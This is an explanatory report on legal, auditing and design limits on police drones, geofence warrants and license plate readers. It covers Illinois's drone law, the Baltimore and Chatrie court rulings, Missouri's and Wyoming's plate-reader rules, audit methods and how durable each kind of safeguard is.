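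The Act's exclusion for military, defence and national security systems depends on how a system is used, not who owns it. If an army lends a face-matching drone to the police, the Act applies while they use it for police work. A government could try to avoid the Act by describing a protest as a national security matter. Most rescue work raises none of these questions, because a person detector does not identify anyone. An aid agency that matched faces in a shelter would not be doing law enforcement, so Article 5(1)(h) would not cover it, but European data protection law would.

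### Illinois's drone law

Illinois's 2013 Freedom from Drone Surveillance Act bans police from using drones except in listed cases. The main exceptions, from the Illinois General Assembly's *725 ILCS 167/15* and guidance by the Illinois Attorney General, are as follows.

| Situation | Condition |
|---|---|
| Police have a search warrant | The warrant lasts 45 days, and a judge may renew it for good cause |
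| Swift action is needed to prevent imminent harm to life | Officers need reasonable suspicion, and the flight may last no more than 48 hours |
| A person is missing | Police must not be running a criminal investigation at the same time |
| Police need pictures of a crime or crash scene | They must try to photograph only the scene and then leave; private property requires a warrant or consent |
| There is a disaster or public health emergency | The event must meet the definition in the state's emergency management law |

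The condition on missing-person flights is a simple purpose limitation, since police can't use the search for a hiker as cover for a search for a suspect. *725 ILCS 167/17* bans face recognition on board the drone and, because police can match faces long after a flight, also bans running anything the drone gathered through face-recognition software later. Police may do the later matching only to counter a credible terrorist threat or in urgent circumstances that they can justify.

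Illinois lawmakers widened the list of permitted police drone flights after a gunman killed seven people at an Independence Day parade in Highland Park in 2022. The *Drones as First Responders Act*, passed the following year, let police fly drones over parades and festivals and send them to emergency calls. DroneDJ, a trade site, considered it essentially a tweak to the state's 2013 law. Capitol News Illinois reports that the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois, whose staff had helped design the 2013 law, stayed neutral because the bill limited when police could fly and how long they could keep the recordings.

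The Illinois law's exception for public events excludes political protests. Under that law, the nine Los Angeles flights over the No Kings rally before the dispersal order would have needed a warrant or another exception, such as a specific danger to life. Illinois police gained new powers after an emergency through a public bill that named the new uses, while San Francisco police flew patrols first and asked for a broader policy afterwards.

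### Courts and records of movement

Where no statute specifies the purpose, an American court may still decide that police surveillance was a search under the Fourth Amendment, and a search usually requires a warrant. The most important case on aerial surveillance comes from Baltimore. In a six-month pilot in 2020, the city's police used aircraft with wide-area cameras that, according to EFF, recorded 90 per cent of the city for an estimated 12 hours a day. When someone reported a violent crime, analysts could track the people and cars near the scene before and after the crime.

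People appeared only as dots in the Baltimore police's aerial images, and a divided panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and four other states, first ruled for the police. *En Banc Court Shoots Down Aerial Surveillance Program* (2021) summarises the panel's view that the cameras could not identify anyone and watched only short-term movements in public. The full court reversed that decision by eight votes to seven in June 2021. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the majority reasoned that police could identify people from the pattern of their movements, because they kept 45 days of images and could compare them with other records. The majority therefore found it unconstitutional to examine the images without a warrant.

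Baltimore's surveillance flights had been over for eight months when the court ruled. According to Justia's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the city had let the programme lapse, deleted most of the images and asked the court to dismiss the appeal as moot. The court refused because police still held the images that had proved useful. The ruling makes it harder for police in the five states it covers to start a similar programme, but it came too late to protect people in Baltimore from the flights.

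The newest Supreme Court ruling concerns phone records. The case began in May 2019, when a robber took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). Police had no name, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on every phone inside a given area at a given time. Google first supplied records without names for 19 phones that had been within 150 metres of the building during the hour around the robbery. Police then asked for more location data on nine of the phones, and later for the identities of three users, including Okello Chatrie.

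On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police had carried out a search by using a geofence warrant. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the 6–3 majority that users don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do". Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy in the location data. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) compares the case with *Carpenter* (2018), in which the Court reached the same conclusion about days or months of phone-mast records. *Chatrie* extends the protection to a few hours of location data.

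The Supreme Court's decision doesn't ban geofence warrants. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* notes that the majority left lower courts to decide whether the warrant in the case was specific enough. A judge may well approve a search of 19 phones near a robbery but refuse a search of 19,000 near a protest.

Neither ruling decides whether police need a warrant to search plate-reader records. Drivers can argue that a month of sightings reveals their habits much as the Baltimore images did. Police can answer that the law requires plates to be displayed publicly. They can also argue that plate readers record a car only where there is a camera, while Google logged a phone's position about every two minutes, including indoors. This second argument weakens as a city installs more cameras.

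### Plate-reader rules in 2026

State governments have moved faster than the courts on license plate readers. The devices have been used in the United States since 1998 (Schwartz and Alajaji, 2026, *EFF's State Legislative Agenda to End ALPR Mass Surveillance*), but much of the political pressure came in the summer of 2026, after news reports that officers had tracked former partners.

On September 16, Missouri's governor, Mike Kehoe, signed an executive order on automated license plate readers. Agencies must delete most records within 30 days and may not link the readers to face recognition, and suppliers may not sell or share the data (Missouri Governor's Office, *Governor Kehoe Signs Executive Order Establishing Safeguards on Automated License Plate Readers*, 2026). Guidance issued two weeks later calls for officers to state a legitimate purpose for each search and for agencies to audit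 searches every month.

Reports differ on how binding the guidance is. Lartey describes it as rules, while Benchaabane (2026), in *Mo. Governor Unveils New Safeguards for Police License Plate Cameras*, calls it a set of recommendations. The governor's announcement helps explain the difference. The order covers state agencies and local forces that receive state funding, but only encourages other forces to comply. It applies only until the legislature passes its own law.

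Wyoming lawmakers are considering much stricter limits. An earlier bill, the Wyoming Legislature's *Biometric data and license plate readers*, would have barred government bodies from using license plate readers to identify vehicles, but lawmakers did not take it up in February 2026. Representative Daniel Singh, one of its sponsors, presented a new draft to a committee in July, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Groundbreaking Bill Would Give Wyoming Residents Property Rights Over Their Data* (2026). A select committee is now sponsoring the new draft, according to Hall's *Lawmakers aim to protect privacy, limit license plate readers like Flock cameras* (2026). The table gives its terms as Lartey described them in October, along with a proposal from the Arizona State Legislature.

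| | Missouri order | Wyoming bill | Arizona proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What cameras may record | Plates and vehicle details | Plates only | Plates only, with no images of a vehicle's occupants or contents |
| Time limit | Delete most records within 30 days | Delete within three minutes unless the plate is relevant to an investigation or a violation | Check each plate against the alert lists within three minutes |
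| Searches of past movements | Allowed, for a legitimate purpose | Almost impossible, because few records remain | Banned |

State Senator Chris Rothfuss called the Wyoming bill the most restrictive in the country. New Hampshire already had a three-minute limit like the one in the bill. The plates-only rule would change officers' work more. They could no longer search for a white minivan with bumper stickers, or for a kidnapper's van when the witness had not seen the plate.

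Missouri's purpose rule leaves much more room for argument than its deletion deadline. The order limits the readers to "legitimate criminal justice and lifesaving purposes". A strict reading would exclude searches for civil immigration enforcement, but a police force that wants to help federal agents could try to argue that its search concerns a crime.

Florida's governor ordered the removal of all plate readers from state highways within 30 days, but the order leaves cameras on city streets in place (Mitchell, 2026, *DeSantis Deals Blow to Controversial Flock Cameras*). Rhode Island's governor announced a 60-day review and urged towns to stop installing new cameras in the meantime (Rhode Island Governor's Office, 2026, *Governor McKee Takes Action on Automated License Plate Readers*).

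### What audits catch

Missouri's rules rely mainly on monthly audits to detect misuse. How well the audits work depends on how the auditor chooses searches to examine. Suppose a police force makes 10,000 plate searches a month, and one officer makes ten improper ones. An auditor who reads 100 entries at random has about a 10 per cent chance of picking at least one improper search. Over a year, the chance rises to about 70 per cent. But the auditor still has to recognise the search as improper, which is difficult if the officer typed "stolen vehicle" as the reason.

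Software can do better by counting how often each officer looks up each plate. Such a count would have immediately exposed the police chief in Braselton, Georgia, who searched for two people's cars about 600 times. Flock's optional feature for scanning search logs looks for suspicious patterns in much the same way. Counting repeat searches will not catch an officer who needs only one, and an internal audit will not help much if the results go to the chief who made the searches.

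Police can also compare each search with their case files so that an officer can't invent a reason, but even this may fail. Lartey reports that an officer in San Jose, California, searched for a woman who had accused the officer's cousin of domestic violence, and then told the cousin where she was. An auditor who checked only for a matching case might have passed the search, since the woman's complaint could have supplied one. The auditor would also have to know that the officer was related to the suspect.

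San Jose fired the officer, but prosecutors did not bring charges, at least partly because California's criminal law on unauthorised searches doesn't cover plate-reader data. Californians can sue over harm from a breach of the state's plate-reader rules, but only if they find out about the search. This gap exists even though California has regulated the readers for about a decade. In 2020 the state auditor examined four agencies and found they had done little to check their officers' searches. At one of them, the Los Angeles police, 99.9 per cent of 320 million stored images showed vehicles that were not on a hotlist when the camera recorded them.

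Missouri's order goes further on penalties. Misuse triggers disciplinary proceedings, a criminal referral where appropriate, and a report to the state official who can seek to revoke an officer's licence. The report matters because an officer who is fired but keeps their licence can apply to another force. Nevada lawmakers have requested a bill to require independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nevada legislators target Flock cameras with license plate reader bill request*. Outside auditors would solve the problem of chiefs reviewing their own searches, though they would know even less than chiefs do about officers' relatives.

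### Limits built into the equipment

Designers can also make some kinds of misuse difficult, for example by processing images on the device. A camera that analyses its own video and sends out only a label such as "smoke" or "one person" leaves no central archive to search later. Google did something similar with phone locations. I Am Not the Product, a privacy site, reports that the company moved users' location histories onto their own devices in 2023 and stopped answering geofence warrants in 2025. Police can't obtain data from a company that no longer holds it, though Microsoft, Uber and others still keep location data on their servers. The protection is weaker on a police drone because the police own the device and can change a setting to stream the full video, or read it from the memory card.

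Sending only small crops of the image, as Venkat and Anjali propose for rescue drones, removes most bystanders and much of the background. The crop may still show a person's face if the camera has zoomed in far enough. A designer could therefore also limit the detail by shrinking every crop to 80 pixels per metre, which is enough to tell a person from an animal, or send only a position and no image. A software update can reverse any of these choices, and rescuers will sometimes want it to, for example when a pilot needs a closer look to decide whether a shape in the bush is a hiker.

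A system with no identity database can't name anyone, but its operator can pass recordings to an agency that has one. Leaving out the database therefore works best when recordings are also deleted, or when the law bans matching them later, as in Illinois. It offers very little protection against plate readers. Missouri forbids linking them to face recognition, but police can already look up a plate in the state's vehicle register.

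Expiry by default means the system deletes a record unless somebody acts to keep it. Designers can strengthen this safeguard by encrypting each day's records with a separate key and destroying the key on schedule, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. But copies that an officer exported in readable form survive, and an administrator may be able to lengthen the retention period for future records. Most rules also let police keep whatever is relevant to an investigation, as Baltimore's did with images police found useful.

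Access logs record who searched for what but don't block any searches, so they deter only officers who expect someone to read them. A dishonest administrator might delete entries. To make deletions detectable, each entry can include a short code that the system calculates from the entry before it, so that removing one entry makes all the later codes wrong. Someone outside the agency has to hold a recent code, because an insider could otherwise recalculate the whole chain. If officers share a password, the log can't identify who ran a search, which is why Missouri's guidance calls for individual accounts.

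Flight-area locks use a drone's satellite position to keep it out of forbidden areas. For years, DJI's drones would not take off or fly in certain zones, such as those around major airports, unless the pilot obtained an unlock. In January 2025 the company replaced these locks in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss, as it had done in several European countries a year earlier, saying that pilots are responsible for flying legally. Days before the change, a small drone had hit a firefighting aircraft over the Los Angeles wildfires, a collision that shows the value of a lock. But rescue teams had sometimes needed to request an unlock before they could fly, and such a delay could be fatal.

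DJI's locks protected aircraft and sensitive sites, not the privacy of people on the ground. A rescue agency could use the same method to confine a drone to its search area, so that an operator couldn't fly it over a nearby neighbourhood. But the agency would set the boundary and could change it. As the DJI case shows, the manufacturer can also remove a lock through an update without asking the public it protects.

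### Which limits last

A limit may work well until the people in charge change. The table gives a judgement of how well each type of limit would work after a change of government, a change of supplier or an emergency.

| Limit | New government | New supplier | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional ruling | Lasts until a court overturns it | Lasts | Police can often act first if a life is in danger |
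| Statute | Lasts until the legislature changes it | Lasts | Usually allows exceptions, and lawmakers may widen them |
| Executive order | A new governor can cancel it | Lasts | The governor can suspend or change it |
| Setting in a product | Officials can order a change | May disappear with the old product | An administrator can switch it off |
| Deletion of past records | The records stay out of reach | Lasts, if the old supplier also deleted its copies | The records stay out of reach |

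Statutes are the best overall of the rules on future conduct. They apply to a police force whichever company it buys from, and a new mayor or police chief can't cancel them. Their emergency exceptions are safer with a fixed time limit, such as the EU's 24 hours or Illinois's 48, than when officials decide how long the emergency lasts. Expiry dates on the powers themselves are a weaker safeguard because legislators can renew the powers, as Congress repeatedly did with Section 215 of the Patriot Act.

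All the limits in the table except the deletion of existing records depend on a government that obeys its own courts and laws. The Taliban could not have searched Afghan soldiers' fingerprint records if the previous government had destroyed them. But a new government that inherits the cameras can start recording on its first day. A city worried about how a future government might use its cameras therefore has reason to consider how quickly it could take them down, as well as how soon it deletes the recordings.
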